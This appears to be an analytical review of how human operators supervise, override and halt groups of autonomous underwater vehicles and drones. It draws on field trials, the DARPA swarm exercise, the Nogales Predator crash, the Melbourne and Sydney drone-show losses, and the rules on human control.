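In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Tan and Chitre, researchers in Singapore, model their vehicle's software on the crew of a submarine. A program called the Signaling Officer decodes orders from outside and passes them to the Captain, another program. The Captain queries a pool of planning programs to find which can handle the task, then assigns it to one. The points that this planner produces go to the Executive Officer, then to the Navigator, which plans a path around obstacles, and finally to the Pilot, which sets the bearing, speed and depth.

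An order therefore enters near the top, and the lower levels can still steer around a rock that the operator doesn't know about. But the order depends on every program below it. If no planning program can handle the type of task, the Captain aborts the mission. This hierarchy is inside each vehicle and does not determine which vehicle commands the group.

Tan and Chitre tested the system off Tuas, Singapore, in August 2012. In one mission, a vehicle interrupted its planned survey to pass over a simulated target a second time. The software triggered the change itself. The test therefore shows that the hierarchy can replace a plan during a dive, but not how it handles an operator's order to do so.

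### Limits and aborts that need no contact

The Singapore operator can also set limits before the dive. The Safety Officer program checks that the vehicle stays inside an area she has drawn, and monitors its depth, its height above the seabed and its tilt. If something is wrong, it notifies the Captain, which aborts the mission. These limits work without a link to the ship. But as Tan and Chitre describe it, the abort depends on the Captain, so it may fail if the Captain has crashed.

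A later Porto system, described in *Mixed-Initiative Planning of Networked Vehicle Systems* (Pinto, 2017), avoids this weakness. Its vehicles carry their own planner, T-REX. A small separate component monitors T-REX and, if the planner stops running, sends an abort directly to the vehicle's control software. In the older system of Correia and colleagues, the operator or the plan supervisor could abort a manoeuvre at any stage. However, the paper's diagram attaches a condition to the abort that the text doesn't explain, and the abort would be of little use if it worked only when the vehicle was healthy.

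The designer also has to decide what the vehicle does after an abort. The torpedo-shaped vehicles in the trial by Cosimo and colleagues can be up to 0.35 kilograms heavier or lighter than the water they displace, so one that only stopped its motor could sink or float to the surface.

### Planning with the operator between dives

The Porto operators could seldom correct a vehicle under water, so they did most of their overriding before it left. Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues (2015), in *On Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, tested this approach with three vehicles that searched Leixões harbour for mine-like objects. The operator marked areas on a map and chose a type of sensor for each. The planner then assigned the tasks to vehicles and ordered them to minimise the total time. The operator could inspect and simulate the plan, change the tasks and request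 another plan, and the vehicles didn't start until she approved. After the first survey, she picked out suspicious objects in the sonar images and sent the vehicles back to photograph them.

Once they had started, the vehicles followed their plans without adjustment, so a delay in one task carried over to the rest. Journeys between points differed from the planned time by an average of 40 to 60 seconds, depending on the vehicle, and surveys by an average of 23 to 108 seconds. One reason was that the planner had not allowed time for the vehicles to surface and correct their position by GPS. Such errors matter more when several vehicles have to meet, or when the operator is waiting for one to come back into contact.

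For a trial from a Portuguese navy ship in 2017, the group added a way to change tasks during the mission. LSTS's *Towards the control of multiple vehicles for seabed surveys*, a note from the Porto laboratory, explains that the operator sets the longest time a vehicle may stay away from its base and can add or remove tasks and vehicles at any time. Her changes take effect in the planner at once, but according to *Mixed-initiative Task Planning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, a set of slides on the work, vehicles follow their current plans until they return and receive new ones.

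The time limit determines how long an order waits. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the survey area is five minutes from the base, and the stop at the base takes no time.

| Longest time away | Average wait for a new order | Longest wait | Share of time spent surveying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 7.5 min | 15 min | 33% |
| 30 min | 15 min | 30 min | 67% |
| 60 min | 30 min | 60 min | 83% |

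Cutting the limit from 60 to 30 minutes halves the wait but reduces the share of time spent surveying by 17 percentage points. Cutting it again to 15 minutes reduces that share by another 33 points. With three vehicles on a 30-minute limit, the operator could stagger their returns so that one arrives every ten minutes. An urgent new task would then wait five minutes on average if any vehicle could do it. To take a task away from a particular vehicle, the operator would still have to wait for that vehicle to return. If she gave the task to another vehicle in the meantime, both might do it.

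In a test of this newer approach in Leixões harbour, one of three vehicles failed because of a faulty depth sensor. The system automatically gave the failed vehicle's tasks to another vehicle, which completed them. Each vehicle also had a target time for each point on its route, so it could speed up if it fell behind. Most differences from the planned times were under three seconds.

A vehicle can also make contact without returning to base. Pinto describes an experiment to track ocean sunfish in which underwater vehicles travelled in a square around a fish's reported position and surfaced at every corner to correct their navigation. The operator could request further surveys by Wi-Fi or satellite. At one metre per second, a square with 600-metre sides would give the operator a chance to do so every ten minutes.

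If the operator orders one of these vehicles to carry out her own plan, that plan takes precedence and T-REX switches off automatically. T-REX still tracks the vehicle's state and can collect new goals, but it can't issue commands until she reactivates it. This avoids one of the problems of returning a vehicle to autonomous control, which is that the planner may restart with outdated information.

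Between contacts, the operator's map shows a simulated position for each vehicle, much like the predictive display for swarms but based on the approved plan. The map is corrected whenever a real report arrives. If a report arrives late, for example that a vehicle started work an hour ago, the shore-based planner records the event at the time it happened and changes the plan only if the two conflict. Until a report arrives, the positions on the map are estimates, and they will be least accurate when a vehicle has broken down, which is when the operator most needs to find it.

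### Recent trials

The trial by Cosimo and colleagues took place off La Spezia, Italy, in water about 100 metres deep. It used a leader, a follower and a third vehicle that served as a gateway buoy. The operator could trigger one change during the dive, a search for a better depth for communication. The leader then measured the speed of sound on its way down and chose the depth where sound travelled slowest. As it rose towards the surface and descended again, it ordered the follower every five seconds to move to that depth. If a descent allowed 20 attempts and each had an independent 20% chance of success, the follower would have a 99% chance of receiving at least one order.

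Other recent tests gave the operator a similarly small role or focused mainly on something else. In a test at the facility described in *Marinarium* (2026), a remote operator sent a start command by acoustic link, and an underwater vehicle approached a surface vessel and dived beneath it. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a reservoir test that collected communication and navigation data from three small vehicles and an acoustic base station. At a new trials site in Plymouth, visitors to a control centre watched live tracking data from underwater vehicles, relayed by an uncrewed surface vessel, according to Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test* (2026). Live tracking helps an operator decide whether to intervene, but it doesn't show that her command would reach the vehicles.

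In October 2026, two companies launched several underwater vehicles from an uncrewed surface vessel off California for simulated attacks on ships. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) reports repeated successful runs. The runs are evidence that the vehicles could reach their targets, but they don't show whether an operator could have called one back, which matters more for a weapon.

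Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*, reports that removing sea mines still requires human intervention in some cases. Better shared networks may eventually make it easier to intervene remotely. Singsit (2026), in *Saab-led consortium completes first phase of Nato underwater network*, reports that a consortium led by the Swedish company Saab has finished the first phase of a NATO project to build a common underwater mission network.

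### What a trial without a comparison can establish

Most of these reports describe a system and then show that it worked. *Advancing multi vehicle deployments in oceanographic field experiments*, which covers another version of the Porto group's planning tools, states that its purpose is to showcase methods of operation. Unlike simulation, a successful trial provides good evidence that a design is feasible with real modems in real water. It can also expose a missing assumption, as the harbour test did with the time for surfacing.

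A few successful trials are weak evidence of reliability. If an operator sends ten orders and all ten arrive, the true failure rate could still be high, because a system that loses 26% of its orders would deliver ten in a row about one time in 20. The Porto test in which a second vehicle took over the failed one's tasks is a single success.

Cosimo and colleagues compared reception before and after the depth change. For the baseline, the follower sent 100 packets while the vehicles were at randomly chosen depths. After the change, reception improved when the vehicles were about a kilometre apart but hardly changed at shorter distances, where the signal was already strong enough. Because the baseline came first, a change in the sea could account for part of the gain. The size of the gain also depends on how bad reception happened to be at the random depths. The comparison measures the link,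 not the operator's influence on the mission.

A trial of override would need to compare dives in the same area with and without changes by the operator, in random order. The researchers would record when the operator sent each order, when the vehicle received it and when the vehicle acted on it, along with the area surveyed. In a third set of dives, the vehicles would return to base on the same schedule but receive no new orders. This would separate the benefit of the operator's decisions from the survey time lost in returning to receive them.

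## Flight trials, accidents and operational use

An operator can contact an aircraft much faster than a submerged vehicle, but may have far less time to act. Flight trial teams can often wait for better weather, whereas accident investigators study flights that crews made in bad weather. Investigators can often use recorded data to work out which commands the crew gave and how the aircraft responded.

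### Four aircraft supervised outdoors

CBBA, the bidding method used in OPS-USERS, has also been tested in outdoor flights under human supervision. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes three quadrotors and one fixed-wing aircraft that supported a resupply mission by an uncrewed cargo aircraft. The operator entered tasks and changed them during the mission, but did not control individual aircraft. CBBA distributed the tasks she had approved. The team met its objectives in 13 of 14 trials.

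As with the sea trials, this result is better evidence of feasibility than of reliability, since a system that succeeded only 70% of the time would do at least this well in about one in 20 series of 14 trials. The success rate also doesn't separate the operator's contribution from the software's. The aircraft could divide up a task only with her approval, but that was a design requirement and doesn't show that she chose the tasks well. The paper attributes the team's ability to cope with failures mainly to tools that monitored the system's health.

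The trials also exposed churning, in which the aircraft keep changing their task assignments and routes. The paper links it to the uncertainties of flying outdoors. For example, if two aircraft are each about 60 seconds from a task and gusts change each estimate by up to five seconds, the task may switch between them each time they replan. If aircraft swapped tasks only for an improvement of at least 10%, the threshold for prompts in OPS-USERS, the other aircraft would have to arrive six seconds sooner to take the task. This would prevent most of these changes. The operator could also pin the task to one aircraft, but would first have to recognise that the changes served no purpose.

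### One commander for 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its final exercise, in November 2021, drones and ground robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Printed tags represented hostile people, explosives and intelligence, and some could disable a robot by Bluetooth.

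One person, the swarm commander, directed the robots through a virtual-reality headset from a room with no view of them. The team prepared a mission plan in advance. The commander triggered each phase and could also issue new orders, such as to inspect a building. A central program chose suitable robots nearby, unless the commander named particular ones. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football.

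The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They classified a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

| Period | Estimates | Classified as overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% |
| Four shifts with simulated robots only | 1,970 | 3.9% |
| Eight shifts at the mock town | 10,211 | 2.9% |
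| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift, with high wind and network failures | 1,250 | 6.1% |

The paper gives the overall figure as 3.2% because it divides the number of overload estimates by the number of normal ones instead of by the total. More seriously, the researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset. They instead used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Watching the display is a large part of the commander's job, so the estimates may have missed some periods of overload, but stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The figures are therefore a better guide to when a commander was busiest than to how often a commander was overloaded.

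Technical problems contributed to overload, as did the number of robots. The longest continuous period of overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, occurred on 17 November, when the mobile-phone network linking the robots kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the system malfunctioned. The second-longest occurred the day before, while the same commander was working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. Designers who want one person to supervise more vehicles may therefore gain more from clearer fault reports than from quicker ways to give orders.

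### How the commanders intervened

When many robots set off together, they often blocked one another. Each robot first tried to find a way out by itself. If it stayed stuck, the commander could override it without taking over control. One option was a "nudge", which moved the robot a fixed distance (upward, for a drone) before it planned a new route. The commander could also stop the robot and give it a new goal, or send it back to the launch area.

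Commanders usually gave the robots time to clear a blockage themselves. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander intervened earlier to get the swarm moving. Writing the orders for these interventions caused some of the overload that day. The exercise did not test whether intervening early cleared the blockages faster.

Choosing particular robots was much more work than letting the software choose. Both commanders said it raised their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone. Manual selection became necessary when real and simulated robots were mixed, because the software would assign either kind to a task. One commander had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch real ones near the safety crew. An operator may hardly notice the effort of assigning one task to a particular aircraft, but doing so for dozens of tasks could take up all her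 attention.

The commanders also lost the information they needed to intervene. At one point the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and one commander recalled, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at five metres per second would have been 150 metres from its displayed position. On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of an older model began falling almost as soon as the commander launched the mission plan at 13:31. Colleagues asked for the others to be recalled, but the commander was receiving no position data and could not issue orders until it was restored. Recall attempts began at 13:37.

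The equipment caused that delay, not the commander's judgement. An emergency recall should not depend on a working map. The launch area was known, and each drone could have tried to return to it without the commander knowing its position.

The finding that one person can command 100 robots needs some qualification. Both commanders were core developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017. Other people watched for safety, replaced batteries and ran the central program. The count of 100 also included simulated robots, and no commander working alone deployed 100 real ones in any recorded shift. On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles from a pool of 91 real and 30 simulated ones. The last shift had 140 real robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

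The exercise is still strong evidence that one expert can direct dozens of real robots through high-level orders for up to three and a half hours at a time. Adams and colleagues did not measure how much the interventions improved the missions, so the exercise adds little to the laboratory evidence on that question. Commercial trials can leave even more questions unanswered. Thales puts one operator in charge of several drones in its SwarmMaster trials, but a buyer can't tell from that alone whether the operator can reassign one drone or stop them all over a poor radio link.

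### A missed step at Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a US border mission crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The accident involved only one aircraft, but it began with a handover from one control console to another, and groups of vehicles also need reliable handovers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

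The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the second. The function of one lever depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
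|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the second console's lever in the middle. During the flight, the first console locked up and the pilot switched to the second. The checklist required him to set the second console's levers to match the first console's before switching, which meant moving this lever forward. He did not consult the checklist, so the lever was still in the middle when the second console took control, and this shut off the fuel.

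The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main flight display omitted engine data because the camera operator did not need them. Another screen listed faults without ranking them by urgency, and the same warning tone sounded for every kind of fault. The pilot also found it hard to tell whether the second console had locked up. According to the NTSB, it had not, and he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

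Instead, he sent the aircraft into its lost-link behaviour, a preset route that it flies by itself until the ground station restores contact. The aircraft began the route as programmed, but without engine power it sank until the ground antenna could no longer reach it, and its software could not reopen the fuel valve. The lost-link route was meant for an aircraft that had lost its controller but could still fly, not for one with a working console and no engine power.

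The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Nogales accident was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor required by the operating approval. It also criticised the lever's double function and the repeated, unresolved console failures. Two years earlier, a US Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way, but managed to restart it. That earlier incident makes it harder to treat the Nogales accident as one person's lapse.

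After the crash, the ground station's designers proposed blocking a transfer when the levers on the two consoles disagree. Raft similarly checks that a machine's log matches the leader's. But a strict block could be dangerous in an emergency, because the failed console may not be able to report its settings. It would be safer to compare the new console's settings with those the aircraft is using. The software could then keep the fuel valve open until the pilot deliberately changed it.

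### Five hundred drones over Melbourne

Light shows now use some of the largest groups of aircraft that one crew controls. On 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), gives an unusually precise record of an attempt to halt a group.

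Each drone followed its own timed route, at times about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they depended on keeping to their routes and timing. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch, which begins with a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | The control station shows errors for 45 drones |
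| By about 18:31:10 | It shows another 78 drones out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot's first order to hold position reaches no drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The first order failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. The mistake caused a delay of only five seconds, but it is easy to prevent. If the operator gives a stop order without selecting any vehicles, the software could send it to all of them or immediately prompt her to confirm whether she means the whole group.

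The drones received the second order, to hold, but could not stay in position because the wind in the show area was more than twice the published limit. Some collided, some crossed the boundary of the permitted area, and others switched to emergency modes that brought them down on the water. An operator therefore needs to see whether the vehicles can carry out an order, as well as whether they have received it.

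Direct control worked for individual drones. The co-pilot took over one that was flying away, and the pilot told the co-pilot to switch off its motors. The pilot also ordered seven drones that were still trying to perform the show to return home. But by then more than 400 were reporting errors, far too many for two people to handle one at a time.

The best opportunities to intervene came earlier. The night before, the pilot had noticed that the wind was above the limit and reduced a planned test to a short hover with ten drones. On the day of the show, wind readings at ground level reached 14 knots. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured gusts at show height, but launched without measuring them. The control station displayed the wind affecting the drones in flight, but the pilot did not know it could do this, and the software gave no warning when the wind exceeded the limit.

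The pilot was also answering the client's questions and doing tasks that were normally the co-pilot's, and was probably under pressure to go ahead. The operator has since introduced test flights to measure the wind, a second approved pilot at every show, and several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. These decision points require human approval while the drones are still over the launch area. With them in place at Melbourne, the crew would have had to approve the move towards the harbour when about a quarter of the swarm was already showing errors.

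### The Sydney show in May 2026

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a show at Cockle Bay in Sydney. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to publish its report in the last quarter of the year. The explanation so far comes from SkyMagic, which ran the show.

SkyMagic told SBS News that radio conditions changed unexpectedly after take-off and made the drones' positions less accurate (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*). Some drones began emergency landings in response. Those that reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, shut down and fell into the water. The company had not encountered the problem in testing, rehearsal or the final pre-launch checks.

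The festival's spokesperson said the operators identified a technical issue and decided to stop the show. The public statements suggest that the crew could end the performance, but they don't specify which commands the operators used, whether they could steer a single drone, or whether they could cancel an emergency landing once it had begun.

Witnesses also disputed part of the company's account. SkyMagic said that no drone left the safety boundary and that the crew responded promptly and followed its manual. However, *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) quotes a witness who told the ABC that drones crashed onto the marina within metres of people. No injuries were reported. Flight data should help settle where the drones fell, but the investigators would also need the command record to judge whether the crew could have prevented any of the losses.

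Sydney lost about 9% of its drones and Melbourne 85%. The faults and the aircraft were different, and the Melbourne drones were flying in wind they could not withstand, so the gap in losses does not show that Sydney had the better controls.

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that responsibility for handling an emergency shifts from the pilot to the aircraft when it is autonomous. The aircraft has to recognise the fault, choose the least dangerous place to land and get there, possibly with damaged systems. The drones that shut down at the geofence had a much simpler response, which was to drop straight down. That is acceptable only if people stay out of the area below, so its safety depended on decisions the organisers made before the show.

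### What rules require of the operator

Rules on weapons and civil drones address human control but do not always require a person to approve each action. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must stay within limits of time and area that match its operators' intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback and procedures for switching functions on and off.

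These requirements allow a human-on-the-loop system, as well as one that operates within preset limits when nobody can supervise it live. Their effect depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". The requirement for clear feedback is easier to test. The consoles at Nogales were not weapons controls, but they would have failed such a test because the pilot could not tell that the engine had stopped or whether his console was working.

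Civil rules have mainly limited how many aircraft one pilot may fly. The US rules for small drones that took effect in 2016 barred a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver and required the pilot to be able to direct the aircraft. Such a requirement does not make clear whether the pilot of a swarm must be able to direct each drone or only the group. At Melbourne, the crew could direct the group as a whole or individual drones, but only a few individual drones at a time.

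Australia's aviation regulator had approved the Melbourne show with a height limit of 120 metres. Shortly before the launch, the pilot raised the show to clear a boat's mast and realised that it would exceed the limit. Another company pilot suggested that the surrounding buildings provided some shielding, and the show went ahead. The ATSB found that the crew's failure to comply with the regulator's limits did not contribute to the accident. At Nogales, however, the NTSB included the flight instructor's absence in the probable cause. When an approval sets conditions such as an extra person or a lower height, somebody has to check before the flight that the crew has met them.

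Anthony Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a review of the ethics of teaming people with drone swarms, he writes that people must be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. He warns that organisations tend to turn these principles into logs, checklists and confirmation prompts. An operator may then be formally responsible without a practical chance to interrupt.

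Longo also warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. The accident reports partly support this. Both investigations found pilot errors, although the pilots were working with a lever that could stop the engine and a wind display that gave no warning. But the investigators also looked beyond the pilots and recommended changes to the equipment, an example of the wider review that Longo thinks responsibility requires.

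### Speed, jamming and limits set in advance

Some designers and military writers argue that live approval is impractical because events move too fast or an enemy can jam the radio link. Scharre made a version of this argument for swarms that decide locally. The usual reply is that people can set limits before the mission, such as where the vehicles may go, what they may do without approval, and when they must stop. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory supervision.

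The Melbourne incident supports the argument about speed. The pilot first tried to halt the swarm about a minute after the first errors appeared, and the station lost contact with most of the drones within another minute or so. A clear warning might have let the pilot react faster, but the swarm began moving just half a minute or so after the first errors, which left little time to recognise the problem, decide on a response and select 500 drones.

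The accident also supports the reply, because software could have enforced a limit set in advance without the pilot. The manufacturer had set a wind limit and the control station displayed the wind speed, but the software did not link the two. A limit that only the crew can apply fails if they do not notice it has been exceeded, and is little faster than live approval. A rule that kept the swarm over the launch area whenever more than 5% of the drones were out of position would probably have stopped the move towards the harbour, since about 9% were already showing errors within 15 seconds of take-off. The drones would still have been flying in too much wind, so the crew would have needed a safe way to land them.

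The Nogales accident shows how an advance instruction can fail even when the aircraft follows it. The lost-link route depended on a running engine and included no place to crash safely if contact was never restored. The NTSB also found that pilots did not know where the aircraft would fly first on this route. One pilot entered the required height at take-off but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. Advance instructions therefore need updating during the mission, and the operator needs to see what the vehicle would do if the link failed at that moment.

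The swarm exercise at Fort Campbell suggests that a limit such as "stay west of this road" may be easier to work with than a detailed plan. One commander found that the prepared mission plans took little work to run, but said they could not really be amended when new threats appeared. The commanders had to write separate orders instead, which helped overload them. Robots given only a limit are free to respond to what they find, whereas a fixed sequence of tasks may become useless after the first surprise.

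None of these cases involved deliberate jamming. The network at Fort Campbell failed by accident, and the company at Sydney reported that early indications pointed away from foul play. An enemy could jam the link at a critical moment, or also interfere with satellite navigation so that a drone could not determine whether it was inside its permitted area. The drones at Sydney landed when their positions were in doubt, which was reasonable over a cleared harbour. The equivalent for an armed aircraft would be to stop attacking when it could not confirm that it was inside its permitted area. An enemy who knew of this rule could protect a target by jamming, so commanders would be under pressure to relax it.
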